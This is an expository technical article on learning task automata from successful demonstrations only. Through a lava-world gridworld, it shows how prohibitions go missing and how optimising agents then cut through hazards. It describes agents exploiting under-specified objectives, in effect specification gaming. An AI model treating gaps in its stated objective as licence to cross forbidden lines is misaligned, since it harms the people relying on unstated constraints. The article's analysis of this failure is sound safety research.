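# Missing safety constraints in task automata learned only from successful demonstrations

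## Task automata, demonstrations and prohibitions

A task automaton is a small state machine that defines a task by the sequences of events that complete it. It reads the events of an episode in order, changing state along the way, and accepts the sequence if the automaton finishes in one of a few designated states. Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, use task automata for tasks whose steps have an order or in which the right action depends on earlier events. In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues describe an agent that has to collect coffee for a guest on a couch, then turn on the television, then go upstairs. Five states are enough to track its progress. The house also contains a carpet and a book, which are irrelevant to the task.

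Writing a task automaton by hand requires knowledge of both the task and formal notation, so some researchers infer one from demonstrations instead. These are recordings of a person or machine doing the task properly. An automaton inferred this way tends to include what the agent must achieve but omit what must never happen, because careful demonstrators avoid forbidden events and the recordings therefore do not contain them.

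### The lava world

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) is the source of a standard example. A robot moves up, down, left or right across a board of square tiles. It must reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it steps in water, it must visit a drying tile before it charges. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) and *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) reuse the scenario on an eight-by-eight board, where wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 regardless of the move it chose. The running example here keeps the rules but leaves out the wind, so every move succeeds.

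Each tile carries one label: e for an empty tile, l for lava, w for water, d for a drying tile and c for a charger. The set of labels, Σ = {e, l, w, d, c}, is the alphabet. (In richer settings, where several facts can be true at once, each symbol of the alphabet is a set of facts.) A trace is the sequence of labels on the tiles that the robot enters during one episode. It leaves out the starting tile, so a trace of four labels is a walk of four steps. An episode ends as soon as the robot charges, whether wet or dry. The robot can physically cross lava and carry on, but the rules of the task forbid it.

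The machine that reads these traces is a deterministic finite automaton, a tuple (Q, Σ, δ, q₀, F). Q is a finite set of states, q₀ is the state in which every run begins, and F is the set of accepting states. The transition function δ takes a state and a label and returns the next state. "Deterministic" means that there is exactly one next state for each such pair. To run a trace, one starts at q₀ and applies δ once for each label; the automaton accepts the trace if the last state belongs to F and rejects it otherwise. The language of the automaton is the set of all traces that it accepts:

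L(A) = { x ∈ Σ* : δ*(q₀, x) ∈ F }

Here Σ* is the set of all finite label sequences, and δ*(q₀, x) is the state the machine reaches from q₀ after processing all of x.

For the lava world, four states suffice.

- *Dry* is the initial state. An empty tile or a drying tile changes nothing for a dry robot, so the machine stays in *Dry* on e and d. Water takes it to *Wet*, the charger to *Charged*, and lava to *Broken*.
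- *Wet* means that the robot has been in water and has not dried off since. The machine stays there on e and w, and d returns it to *Dry*. Both l and c lead to *Broken*.
- *Charged* is the only accepting state. The episode is over, so its transitions are a formality: it loops to itself on every label.
- *Broken* is not accepting, and it too loops to itself on every label. No later event leads out of it. A state of this kind is a sink state, and it is how an automaton encodes a rule that the robot has already violated.

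If the robot carried on after charging, the task would need a fifth state for a robot that has charged and then got wet again, because charging again before drying would break the drying rule.

On the trace w d c, the machine goes from *Dry* to *Wet* at the water, back to *Dry* at the drying tile, and then to *Charged*, so it accepts. On w c, it goes from *Dry* to *Wet* to *Broken*, so it rejects. *L\*LM* includes both sequences among its labelled examples, with the same labels.

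The two traces end on the same kind of tile, which is the reason for using an automaton at all. A reward attached to tiles alone has to give the charger one value, and here its value depends on history. In the 2017 paper Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues express the drying rule as a formula about the past, which in the present labels reads

H( (c ∧ P w) ⇒ (¬w S d) )

H means "at every moment so far", P means "at least once so far" and S means "since". The formula means that whenever the robot is at a charger and has ever been in water, it has stayed out of water since its last visit to a drying tile.

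The same paper shows that numerical rewards can fail even where no memory is needed. It took the simpler task of charging while avoiding lava and fitted a value to each kind of tile using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infers a reward function from behaviour. An agent maximising the fitted reward, with a discount factor of 0.69, avoided the lava and reached a charger. Removing one charging tile, with the reward unchanged, made a route through the lava the one with the highest discounted reward. A fitted reward weighs lava against charging, so a change of map can make crossing lava the better option. The automaton above allows no such trade-off, because no amount of later charging leads out of *Broken*.

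### Goal conditions and prohibitions

The task has one goal condition and two prohibitions. A goal condition requires some event to eventually occur, and here the robot must reach the charger. A prohibition is a rule that some finite sequence of events breaks permanently, whatever happens afterward. The two prohibitions are "never touch lava" and "never charge while wet". The second does not require the robot to visit the drying tile, since a robot that stays out of the water can ignore that tile forever. The robot breaks this rule if it enters water and then reaches a charger without visiting a drying tile in between.

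Computer scientists who verify programs call prohibitions safety properties. They use several names for requirements that something eventually happen. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) classes "eventually s is reached" as a co-safety property, while other authors say "guarantee" or, more loosely, "liveness". Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, informally distinguish what must never happen from what must happen for the task to succeed. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of infinite event sequences is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) give a different proof in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*.

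Amjad and colleagues consider run-time monitoring, where an observer watches a system that may run forever and sees only its trace so far. Once a required good state or a prohibited bad state occurs, the observer can stop, because nothing later can change the verdict. A finite trace can therefore prove that a goal condition has been met or that a prohibition has been broken. While the system keeps running, the trace cannot prove that the goal will never be met or that the prohibition will never be broken, because the system may still reach the charger or the lava.

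A rejection alone does not show which kind of rule is responsible. The negative examples in *L\*LM* include water followed by a charger, which breaks a rule, and water followed by a drying tile, which breaks none but leaves the robot still to charge. The automaton distinguishes the two because w c ends in *Broken*, while w d ends in *Dry*, from which one more label would complete the task.

Manganaris and colleagues use this observation to read prohibitions off an automaton. They first find the dead ends, which are non-accepting states from which no path leads to an accepting state. Then, for each remaining state, they collect the transitions that lead into dead ends and negate their conditions to get a list of what must not happen in that state. In the lava world the only dead end is *Broken*. The procedure gives "not l" for *Dry*, and "not l and not c" for *Wet*, so the charger is the goal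 in *Dry* but forbidden in *Wet*. If an automaton has no dead ends, the procedure finds no prohibitions.

All of this assumes that the observer already knows the rule, since a trace containing lava proves a violation only to someone who knows that lava is forbidden. A trace without lava is what we would expect if lava were forbidden, but it could also occur if lava were irrelevant to the task, like the carpet and the book in the house with the coffee. Distinguishing the labels the robot must avoid from those that simply did not come up requires a model of the whole task, including the sink state.

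Automaton diagrams often omit transitions for legibility. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* treats a missing transition as a loop, so the machine stays in its current state. Under another common convention, the machine rejects when it meets a label for which it has no transition. The four states above have a transition for every label, so the choice of convention makes no difference there. An automaton learned from data without lava has no transition for lava, so lava is harmless under the first convention and causes rejection under the second.

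To train an agent on a task automaton, one attaches reward to it. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a simple reward machine as a state machine with a number on each transition, which the agent receives as reward whenever a label triggers that transition. With 1 on the step from *Dry* to *Charged* and 0 everywhere else, the lava-world automaton rewards the robot for charging, but gives no reward once the robot has broken a rule. Toro Icarte and colleagues handle a prohibition in the same way in their example of a robot that delivers coffee in an office with fragile decorations. If the robot steps on a decoration, the machine moves to a terminal state and the episode ends without reward.

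### Two routes to the charger

The rest of the argument needs a map on which obeying the lava rule has a disadvantage. The smallest convenient one is five tiles wide and three high. S marks the start, # marks a wall, and the other letters are the labels.

```
e  e  e  e  e
e  #  #  #  e
S  e  l  e  c
```

Two routes lead to the charger. The short route runs straight along the bottom row and takes 4 steps, with the trace e l e c. The detour goes up the left side, along the top and down the right side. It takes 8 steps, seven onto empty tiles and the last onto the charger, so its trace is e⁷c. On the short route, the true automaton stays in *Dry* for one step, enters *Broken* on the lava and is still there when the robot reaches the charger, so it rejects the trace. On the detour, it stays in *Dry* for seven steps and then moves to *Charged*. Neither route touches water, so the drying rule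 never applies on this map.

Every demonstration takes the detour. Each is also a success in a strict sense. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) defines a demonstration of a task as a trace that the task's automaton accepts, also called a positive trace. *L\*LM* uses a looser definition, in which a demonstration comes from someone who is trying to do the task but may violate it by mistake, or whose recording may stop halfway. The strict definition is useful here because it rules out noise as an explanation for anything the learner gets wrong.

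### The problem

The learner receives the trace e⁷c, possibly repeated, and is told that it is a success. Such one-sided data are typical. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) observe in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* that learning from demonstrations typically offers only positive examples, and *LATMOS* (2025), a neural task model inspired by automata, also learns from positive demonstrations. Infinitely many automata accept e⁷c, including the true one and the trivial one that accepts every trace. Some of them reject e l e c and others accept it, and the demonstrations cannot distinguish between them because none contains l. If the learner chooses an automaton that permits lava, an agent that prefers short routes has an incentive to take the four steps instead of the eight. The problem is to determine what a learner would need, besides successful demonstrations, to reject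 e l e c and still accept e⁷c.

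## How learning from successes loses a prohibition

A recording of a robot crossing lava, marked as a failure, would supply the information missing from the trace e⁷c, but such recordings are scarce. *LATMOS* gives the example of a hospital assistance robot, for which deliberate failure is unacceptably risky. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, call negative examples challenging and dangerous to collect. Careful demonstrators rarely produce one by accident. Limited access to a system can also be an obstacle. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*, point out that an observer of a black-box system sees what it can do but not what it cannot do.

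Staging a few failures would also show only a small fraction of the ways to fail. *LATMOS* argues that there are far more ways to fail at a task than to succeed, and this holds even in the lava world. In a sequence of eight labels that ends with the robot's first visit to a charger, each of the first seven labels can be e, l, w or d, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384 possible sequences. Of these, 3⁷ = 2,187 avoid lava, and in 1,094 of those the robot is dry when it reaches the charger. The true automaton therefore accepts about one sequence in fifteen.

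### The automaton that accepts everything

With no failures in the data, one very bad answer always fits. Take a single state q, make it both initial and accepting, and let every label loop:

Q = F = {q},  δ(q, σ) = q for every σ in Σ

The machine ends in q after reading any trace, so its language is Σ*, the set of all traces. It accepts e⁷c, and it would accept demonstrations of any other task over the same alphabet. Bordais and Neider place this automaton at one end of a spectrum and the automaton that accepts exactly the recorded traces at the other. In the running example, the second automaton rejects the route through the lava, but it also rejects e⁵c, so it is useless on a map where the detour is two tiles shorter.

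A positive trace can rule out an automaton only if the automaton rejects it. If automaton A accepts all the demonstrations, so does any automaton B that accepts everything A does and more. Positive traces can therefore show that an automaton forbids too much, but never that it permits too much. Removing a prohibition enlarges an automaton's language, so the demonstrations cannot reveal this error. The learning method needs another criterion for choosing A over B. Bordais and Neider, for example, choose the smallest language among automata of limited size.

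### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper, *Language Identification in the Limit*, examines whether enough positive traces would eventually let a learner identify the target language. The setting favors the learner, which receives a "text", an endless sequence of traces from the target language in which every trace of that language appears at least once. After each trace, the learner names a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, on every text for the target, it eventually settles on the correct language and never changes its guess again. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class.

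The theorem, number I.8 in Gold's paper, is that no learner can identify a class of languages in the limit from text if the class contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. Gold stated it for learners that are computer programs, texts generated by a computable function, and guesses that are programs for listing the language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows that the central argument needs none of these assumptions if the texts may be arbitrary. The argument then applies to every function from finite sequences of examples to guesses, whatever its biases or memory.

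The theorem applies to task automata because every finite set of traces has an automaton that accepts exactly that set, and an automaton with a loop can accept infinitely many traces. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* reaches the same conclusion for the regular languages, the languages that finite automata accept.

For any given learner, the proof constructs a text on which that learner fails. Using the labels of the lava world, let Lₙ be the finite language {c, ec, eec, …, eⁿc}, in which the robot crosses at most n empty tiles before it charges, and let L∞ contain eᵏc for every k. Each Lₙ is a proper subset of the next, and all are subsets of L∞. An adversary repeats the traces in L₁ until the learner guesses L₁, then adds e²c and repeats the traces in L₂ until the learner guesses L₂, and so on. If the learner never guesses the current Lₙ, perhaps because it has already guessed L∞, the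 adversary presents traces from that Lₙ forever, and the learner fails on a text for Lₙ. If the learner guesses every Lₙ in turn, it receives a text for L∞ but changes its guess infinitely often, so it never identifies L∞.

The theorem still allows some classes of languages to be identified from positive traces. Gold showed that a learner can identify the class of all finite languages by always guessing exactly the set of traces seen so far. Dana Angluin's general condition from 1980, as Johnson restates it, is that every language L in the class must have a finite subset T such that no language in the class contains T while fitting strictly inside L. Any finite class satisfies this condition, because T can contain one trace of L that is missing from each smaller language in the class. A cap on the number of states therefore makes task automata identifiable from positive traces in principle.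 With five labels and four states, there are at most 4²⁰ × 2⁴ machines, or about 1.8 × 10¹³. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas prove in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that for finite collections, the chance of a wrong identification falls exponentially as the number of random samples grows.

Labelled failures also remove the obstacle. Gold proved that a learner given both positive and negative examples can identify a class much wider than the regular languages. However, he showed in 1978 that fitting an automaton of bounded size to such data is computationally hard.

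A learner may also produce correct traces without knowing the whole language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan found an algorithm that works for any countable list of candidate languages and, from some point on, outputs only valid strings that it has not seen before. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that the algorithm gives up breadth to do this, and they prove that for most collections of languages, a large class of generators cannot both output only valid strings and cover the whole language. Producing only some of the valid traces is not always enough for a robot, because the map limits which traces it can produce. On the small map, it has to judge e l e c and e⁷c in particular.

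Gold's theorem is a poor explanation of why the lava rule goes missing. Suppose the learner only has to determine whether lava matters. It has two candidates, the true language K and a larger language K′ in which lava has no effect. This class is easy to identify in the limit. The learner outputs K until it receives a trace with lava in it, then switches to K′. This works because a text for K′ must eventually include a trace with lava. Demonstrations need not include one, even if crossing lava is acceptable, because a demonstrator who takes the detour out of habit, or who works on maps where lava is never on the way, can produce e⁷c indefinitely.

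Johnson makes a related point about learners that must be right after some fixed number n of examples. Such a learner cannot learn both of two languages that share even one trace, because a text for either can begin with n copies of that trace. Here e⁷c belongs to both K and K′, so after n repetitions of the detour, any learner that gives one answer is wrong about one of the two tasks, whatever n is. This argument is much simpler than Gold's and applies more closely to a robot with a handful of recordings.

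### Merging states

Practical learners compensate for the lack of negative traces by preferring small automata, and the most common way to find one is state merging. In the general scheme Watanabe and colleagues describe, the learner first builds a tree from the demonstrations, with one state for every distinct beginning of a trace. It then merges states two at a time, wherever a compatibility test allows, so that the automaton shrinks but still accepts every demonstration. If two merged states each have an outgoing edge with the same label, the destinations of those edges must also be merged to keep the automaton deterministic.

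Suppose the learner has two positive traces, e c and w d c. In the first, the robot crosses an empty tile and charges. In the second, it gets wet, dries off and charges. With each state named after the labels that lead to it, the tree is:

```
[start] --e--> [e] --c--> [ec]
[start] --w--> [w] --d--> [wd] --c--> [wdc]
```

The states [ec] and [wdc] are accepting and the other four are not. The learner can fuse those four in three steps.

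1. It fuses [start] with [e]. The edge between them becomes a loop, so the robot may now cross any number of empty tiles before it charges or enters water. Every newly accepted trace is correct.
2. It adds [wd] to the fused state. Both [e] and [wd] have an edge labelled c, so [ec] and [wdc] become one accepting state. The machine now has three states and accepts any mixture of e and w d, followed by c. Every one of these traces is correct too.
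3. It adds [w]. The labels e, w and d now all loop on a single state, and c leads from there to acceptance. The machine accepts any sequence of e, w and d followed by c, and that includes w c.

After step 2, the machine is almost correct. The fused state corresponds to *Dry*, [w] to *Wet*, and the accepting state to *Charged*. The machine is slightly too strict because it has no transition for an empty tile after water, so it rejects w e d c, which the task allows. Step 3 removes the one distinction the drying rule depends on. The machine now allows the robot to charge while wet, although neither demonstration shows this.

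Nothing in the two traces rules out step 3. The trace w c does not appear among the demonstrations, but neither do most of the correct traces that the first two steps added. A negative example of w c would block the merge. A larger set of demonstrations might also block it, if the compatibility test uses frequencies. ALERGIA, one of the algorithms that Watanabe and colleagues describe, compares how often each label follows the two states and merges them only if a statistical test finds them compatible. In a large set of recordings, chargers would often follow dry states and never directly follow wet ones. The test could detect that difference, but two traces are far too few for it to do so.

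Lava has no transition at any stage. Merging redirects the tree's existing edges but adds no new labels. If lava appears in none of the demonstrations, it appears in no automaton the learner can build from them, however much it merges.

### Three ways to lose a rule

So the lava rule and the drying rule go missing for different reasons. A rule can also go missing before the learner reads any trace, if the hazard has no label in the alphabet.

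The method of Baert and colleagues, for example, builds its alphabet from the demonstrations instead of starting with a fixed one. It clusters the partial world states that recur in the demonstrations, discards clusters that overlap with the starting states, and treats each remaining cluster as a sub-goal with its own symbol. It then turns each demonstration into a word by adding a symbol the first time the robot reaches the corresponding sub-goal. This suits the assembly tasks it was designed for, where the main problem is to learn which orders of sub-goals are valid. But a hazard that every demonstrator avoids forms no cluster and gets no symbol. If the charger were the only sub-goal the method found on the small map, the route through the lava and the detour would both become the word c, so no automaton could accept one and reject the other. Even if water had a symbol, the method would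 add it only once, so a robot that got wet, dried off, got wet again and then charged would produce the word w d c, the same as a robot that behaved correctly.

If lava has a label but appears in no demonstration, the automaton's treatment of lava depends on the default for missing transitions. When e⁷c is the only demonstration, heavy merging of the non-accepting states gives a machine in which e loops and c leads to acceptance, with no transitions for l, w or d. Under the looping convention, the machine accepts both e l e c and w c. Under the rejecting convention, it correctly rejects both, but it also rejects d c, even though a drying tile does not harm a dry robot. Rejecting by default would also rule out the carpet and the book in the house with the coffee if the demonstrator did not touch them. An agent that relies on the rejecting default avoids lava, but it finds no route on a map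 where the only safe route crosses a drying tile. More demonstrations that go around the lava do not help, because the treatment of lava would still come from the default.

Unlike lava, water appears in the demonstrations, which show the robot drying off between the water and the charger. The learner discarded this information to make the automaton smaller, so more demonstrations or a stricter compatibility test can save the drying rule. Neither can give lava a transition or separate two routes that the alphabet already represents identically.

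### Why the goal usually survives

Every demonstration ends at the charger, so the traces show this requirement directly, unlike the prohibitions. In the tree above, every edge into the two accepting states is labelled c. If the learner merges accepting states only with one another, this remains true after merging. The learned automaton therefore still requires a charger, even if merging removes all the constraints involving water and drying.

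This protection depends on the learner being designed never to merge accepting and non-accepting states. The demonstrations don't justify that rule, because a non-accepting state in the tree means only that no demonstration stopped there, which does not prove that stopping there would be a failure. Without the rule, the learner could reduce the two-state machine from step 3 to a single accepting state with loops on e, w, d and c, and the robot would then complete the task by doing nothing.

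Intermediate goals do not have this protection. Suppose a robot must collect coffee and then go upstairs, and the only demonstration is k u, with k for coffee and u for upstairs. The tree has three states, and only the last is accepting. If the learner merges the first two, k becomes a loop and u still leads to acceptance, so the robot can go upstairs without the coffee. The coffee goal and the drying rule are lost for the same reason, because each requires the automaton to remember an earlier event and merging removes the state that recorded it.

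A recording fault can also remove the final goal. If the operator stops the recorder one tile short of the charger, the trace ends in e and the learner marks an empty tile as the end of the task. If every recording stops short, the charger label, like the lava label, appears in no demonstration.

### Five demonstrations, two automata

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues tested a state-merging learner on the lava world in *Probabilistic Specification Learning for Planning with Safety Constraints*, a 2021 conference paper that they later extended. They used five demonstrations from the earlier work of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues. The learner produces a probabilistic automaton and estimates each transition's probability from how often the demonstrations use it. The probability of a trace is the product of the transition probabilities along its path and the probability of stopping at the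 end. The learner tries a merge, scores the resulting automaton, and keeps the merge if the score improves. Higher values of a parameter α make it merge more aggressively, which gives smaller automata.

With α = 0.4, the learner produced an automaton with nine states. Every accepted trace reached the charger, and Watanabe and colleagues report that the automaton also captured the visit to the drying tile after the robot got wet. But it also required the robot to reach the charger exactly one step after leaving the drying tile, which was never part of the task. Every demonstration that included the drying tile happened to end that way. Light merging preserved both the real drying rule and this coincidence, and nothing in the five traces distinguishes them. Watanabe and colleagues suggest using more samples to fix this.

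With α = 4, the same five demonstrations gave an automaton with two states. The transitions below use the lava world's labels instead of the letters in the published diagram.

| Label | Transition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| e (empty) | stays in the first state | 0.57 |
| w (water) | stays in the first state | 0.17 |
| d (drying tile) | stays in the first state | 0.14 |
| c (charger) | leads to the accepting state | 0.12 |
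| l (lava) | none | none |

Apart from the probabilities, this is the machine that step 3 produced from e c and w d c, and it has lost the drying rule. It assigns the forbidden trace w c a probability of 0.17 × 0.12, or about 0.020, and the correct trace w d c a probability of 0.17 × 0.14 × 0.12, or about 0.003. The forbidden trace is about seven times as probable because visiting the drying tile is now an optional step that lowers the product. Watanabe and colleagues interpret higher probability as stronger preference by the demonstrator, so on their reading the automaton shows a preference for charging while wet over drying off first. They attribute such unwanted merges to the algorithm's minimisation of the structure's size, and they describe the choice of α as an open problem. Their solution is to give the learner the safety rules in advance.

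They also write that the two-state automaton leaves out safety and requires only that the robot reach the charging station. This is correct for the drying rule but overstated for lava. Neither automaton has a transition for lava, and by their definition an automaton accepts a trace only if the trace's probability is greater than zero. Both automata therefore reject every trace that contains lava. They would also reject a trace containing any other label that happened to be missing from the five demonstrations.

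Another experiment in the same paper shows that a larger sample changes this little. An underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, and always avoid coral reefs. From 1,000 sampled traces of successful missions, the learner recovered the exact structure of the true automaton, with probabilities within 0.02 of the correct values. The diagram has transitions for the shipwreck, the fish and open water but none for coral, so the rule about coral still depended on the default for labels that the learner had never seen.

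## How an optimising agent is led through the hazard

A missing rule can cause harm only once an agent acts on the automaton. The agent may be a planner, which computes a route in advance, or a reinforcement learner. Either one searches for the behaviour that scores best on its objective among those the automaton accepts, and the automaton is its only source of information about what the task forbids.

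Heavy merging produces a two-state machine from e⁷c, with states *Working* and *Done*. If missing transitions are read as loops, the machine stays in *Working* on e, l, w and d and moves to *Done*, the accepting state, on c, so it no longer enforces either prohibition.

### The product of map and automaton

An agent that follows an automaton has to track two things at once. The robot's tile determines where it can go next, and the automaton's state records what its history means for the task. The standard way to combine them is the product, whose states are pairs (s, q) of a tile and an automaton state. When the robot moves from tile s to a neighbouring tile s′ with label L(s′), the pair changes as follows:

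(s, q) → (s′, δ(q, L(s′)))

The search starts at the starting tile and q₀, and it succeeds when it reaches any pair whose automaton state is accepting. Each pair contains all the relevant history, so ordinary shortest-path methods apply. The small map has 12 open tiles, so its product with the true automaton has at most 48 pairs, and its product with the over-general automaton has at most 24.

A breadth-first search examines every pair one step from the start, then every pair two steps away, and stops at the first accepting pair. With the true automaton, the short route looks like this:

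(S, *Dry*) → (e, *Dry*) → (l, *Broken*) → (e, *Broken*) → (c, *Broken*)

The search reaches the charger after four steps, but the pair is not accepting and nothing beyond it is either. The search therefore continues until the detour reaches (c, *Charged*) at step eight. With the over-general automaton, the same four moves give a different result:

(S, *Working*) → (e, *Working*) → (l, *Working*) → (e, *Working*) → (c, *Done*)

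The search stops there. It has worked correctly, because e l e c is the shortest trace that this automaton accepts.

Formal guarantees have the same limit. The later planner of Watanabe and colleagues treats a changing environment as an opponent and guarantees that the robot completes the learned task whatever the opponent does. The guarantee covers only the task as the automaton defines it, so if the automaton permits lava, a strategy that crosses lava can satisfy the guarantee.

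The drying rule is equally unprotected. The same group's 2021 planner searches for the highest-scoring path under the learned probabilities. Given the two-state automaton learned from the group's five demonstrations, it would choose w c over w d c on any map where both were possible.

### What each route is worth

Suppose a reinforcement learner receives a reward of 1 on entering the accepting state and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step, so that charging after T steps is worth 0.95ᵀ.

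| Route | Steps | Return with the true automaton | Return with the over-general automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 4 | 0 | 0.815 |
| Detour | 8 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

With the over-general automaton, the lava route has a value 23 percent higher than the detour. Any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 favours the four-step lava route over the eight-step detour. Without discounting, the two routes tie, and the choice depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. Even a robot placed one tile up the detour would turn back, because the charger is five steps away through the lava and seven by the safe route.

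The sink state in the true automaton removes this incentive. A lava route is worth 0 however short it is, while a safe detour of 100 steps is still worth about 0.006. The incentive disappears completely because every move on the small map succeeds. If the short route instead ran alongside the lava and the robot had a probability p of slipping in, its expected return would be (1 − p) × 0.815, which exceeds 0.663 as long as p is below about 0.185. An agent maximising expected return would accept an 18 percent chance of touching lava to save four steps. A robot that enters the sink state loses the reward for charging but receives no further penalty, which is one motive for risk-averse planning.

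Experiments by Manganaris and colleagues suggest that a prohibition can be hard to enforce even when the automaton contains it. In their navigation tasks, nothing physically blocked the unsafe regions, so the agent could learn to avoid them only from the task specification. Two earlier methods, one that ended the episode at a violation and one that adjusted the reward, did not reliably keep the agent out.

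### A map that hides the error

Now suppose the demonstrations came from a map with a wall where the lava was.

```
e  e  e  e  e
e  #  #  #  e
S  e  #  e  c
```

The detour is the only route, so the demonstrator's trace is again e⁷c, and the learner can build the same over-general automaton from it. On this map the agent takes the detour in eight steps and earns 0.663, as it would with the true automaton, and a thousand trials would give the same result. If someone then replaces the wall with lava, the agent crosses the lava on the next run, because the error was in the automaton throughout the successful trials.

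The over-general automaton accepts everything the true one accepts, so the best return it allows is at least as high. The two returns are equal whenever one of its best routes also obeys the missing rule. A trial can therefore expose the missing rule only on a map where some route that breaks it has a return at least as high as the best route that obeys it.

A trial on the map with lava would expose the error to anyone watching for lava, but someone who recorded only success and speed would see an agent that charges in half the demonstrator's time. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, prove a lemma that gives a reason to suspect such an improvement. If the demonstrator's behaviour is the best that the constraints allow, any alternative with a higher return must break a constraint. The detour is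 the best permitted route on the small map, so an agent that earns more than 0.663 there has broken a constraint. The lemma assumes an optimal demonstrator, and Zhang and colleagues do not expect that assumption to hold exactly in practice. If the demonstrator wanders, an agent can earn a higher return without breaking a constraint.

### Imitators and optimisers

An agent that imitates the demonstrations would have avoided the lava without having to learn that lava is dangerous. It does what the demonstrators did in each situation, and every demonstrator moved up from the start. An optimising agent instead learns from the demonstrations what counts as success, then takes the most efficient route to it. That route may cross tiles that no demonstrator entered, which are the tiles the data describe least.

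The demonstrations protect the imitator only in the states they cover. If it is placed on the tile between the start and the lava, it has no example to follow. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes imitation methods as lacking robustness and transferability for similar reasons.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between imitating behaviour and planning a shortest path. They used four mazes with obstacles that the agent could pass through but was supposed to avoid. One agent, trained with IQ-Learn, imitated behaviour directly. Two others planned the shortest path across a learned map of the permitted area, one using a map from SMODICE and the other a map from ICSDICE. The table gives the average number of starts, out of 20, from which each agent reached the goal, followed by the share of time steps it spent in violation.

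| Maze | Imitator | Planner with SMODICE map | Planner with ICSDICE map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 10.0; 12.4% | 18.3; 17.5% | 18.7; 17.4% |
| Wide | 5.0; 0.1% | 17.7; 22.6% | 18.3; 20.0% |
| Disk | 14.3; 4.1% | 19.3; 18.1% | 19.3; 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 7.0; 8.6% | 18.3; 23.0% | 17.3; 20.9% |

The imitator broke the constraint less often than the two planners in every maze, but it frequently failed to reach the goal. In all four mazes, the two planners also earned higher average returns than a planner that knew the true obstacles. They earned the extra return by cutting through places they should have gone around, as the lemma would lead us to expect.

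The comparison is imperfect because the planners had inaccurate constraint maps rather than no constraints, and all three methods had access to some suboptimal data that could include violations. Imitation was also not consistently safer in harder tasks. When a simulated four-legged robot had to stay out of a blocked region, the imitator violated the constraint on an average of 145 out of 1,000 steps, compared with 82 for the agent using ICSDICE, and earned very little reward.

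### A learned reward after a charger disappears

A change of map also exposed the problem in an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, who removed a charger after learning a reward function instead of a task automaton. They had fitted the reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which matches the average reward features seen in the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible about the demonstrator's behaviour. The features recorded whether the robot was on lava, on a charger or wet. After the removal, a safe route to another charger still existed, but a route through lava scored higher under the same reward and discount of 0.69.

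The same effect appears on the small map with invented numbers. Suppose the reward is 1 for charging and −0.4 for entering lava, with the same discount of 0.69. The short route enters lava on its second step and charges on its fourth, so it returns 0.69⁴ − 0.4 × 0.69², or about 0.036. The detour returns 0.69⁸, or about 0.051, so the agent avoids the lava. If the map is one row taller, the detour takes ten steps and returns about 0.024, while the short route still returns 0.036, so the agent crosses the lava.

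Here, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learned a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, rather than an automaton. The lava had its own feature, and the fitted reward kept the agent out of it on the original map. But the penalty for entering lava was finite, so a long enough detour could outweigh it. An over-general automaton has no such penalty, so any shortcut through the lava is enough to lead the agent in. In both cases, the agent avoided lava partly because of the original map's layout, and a small change to the map led it into the lava without any further learning.

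The repairs differ. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note that a different discount factor could have prevented the failure, but choosing one by hand would defeat the purpose of learning the task automatically. An automaton needs a transition from lava to a sink state, which changing the discount factor cannot add. Their own logical specification still worked after the charger was removed, but they had programmed the lava rule into it beforehand and learned only the drying rule from the demonstrations. The experiment therefore supports representing prohibitions explicitly, but it does not show that a learner can recover the lava rule from successful demonstrations. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also argues for explicit prohibitions when rewards are meant to transfer to new tasks.

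### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses incomplete objectives in general. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot is given a proxy objective that includes only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so the robot cannot raise every attribute at once. The possible states s satisfy C(s) ≤ 0, where C and the person's utility U are both continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

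Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum there. The proof is an exchange argument. If an unmentioned attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a mentioned one. This would improve the proxy, so the robot could not have finished optimising.

The second theorem gives conditions under which that minimum is not tolerable. The main one is that, for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, a sufficiently extreme change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any u, however low, there is a threshold such that if the unmentioned attribute's minimum lies below it, optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to u or lower.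 The condition is also necessary for a guarantee this general.

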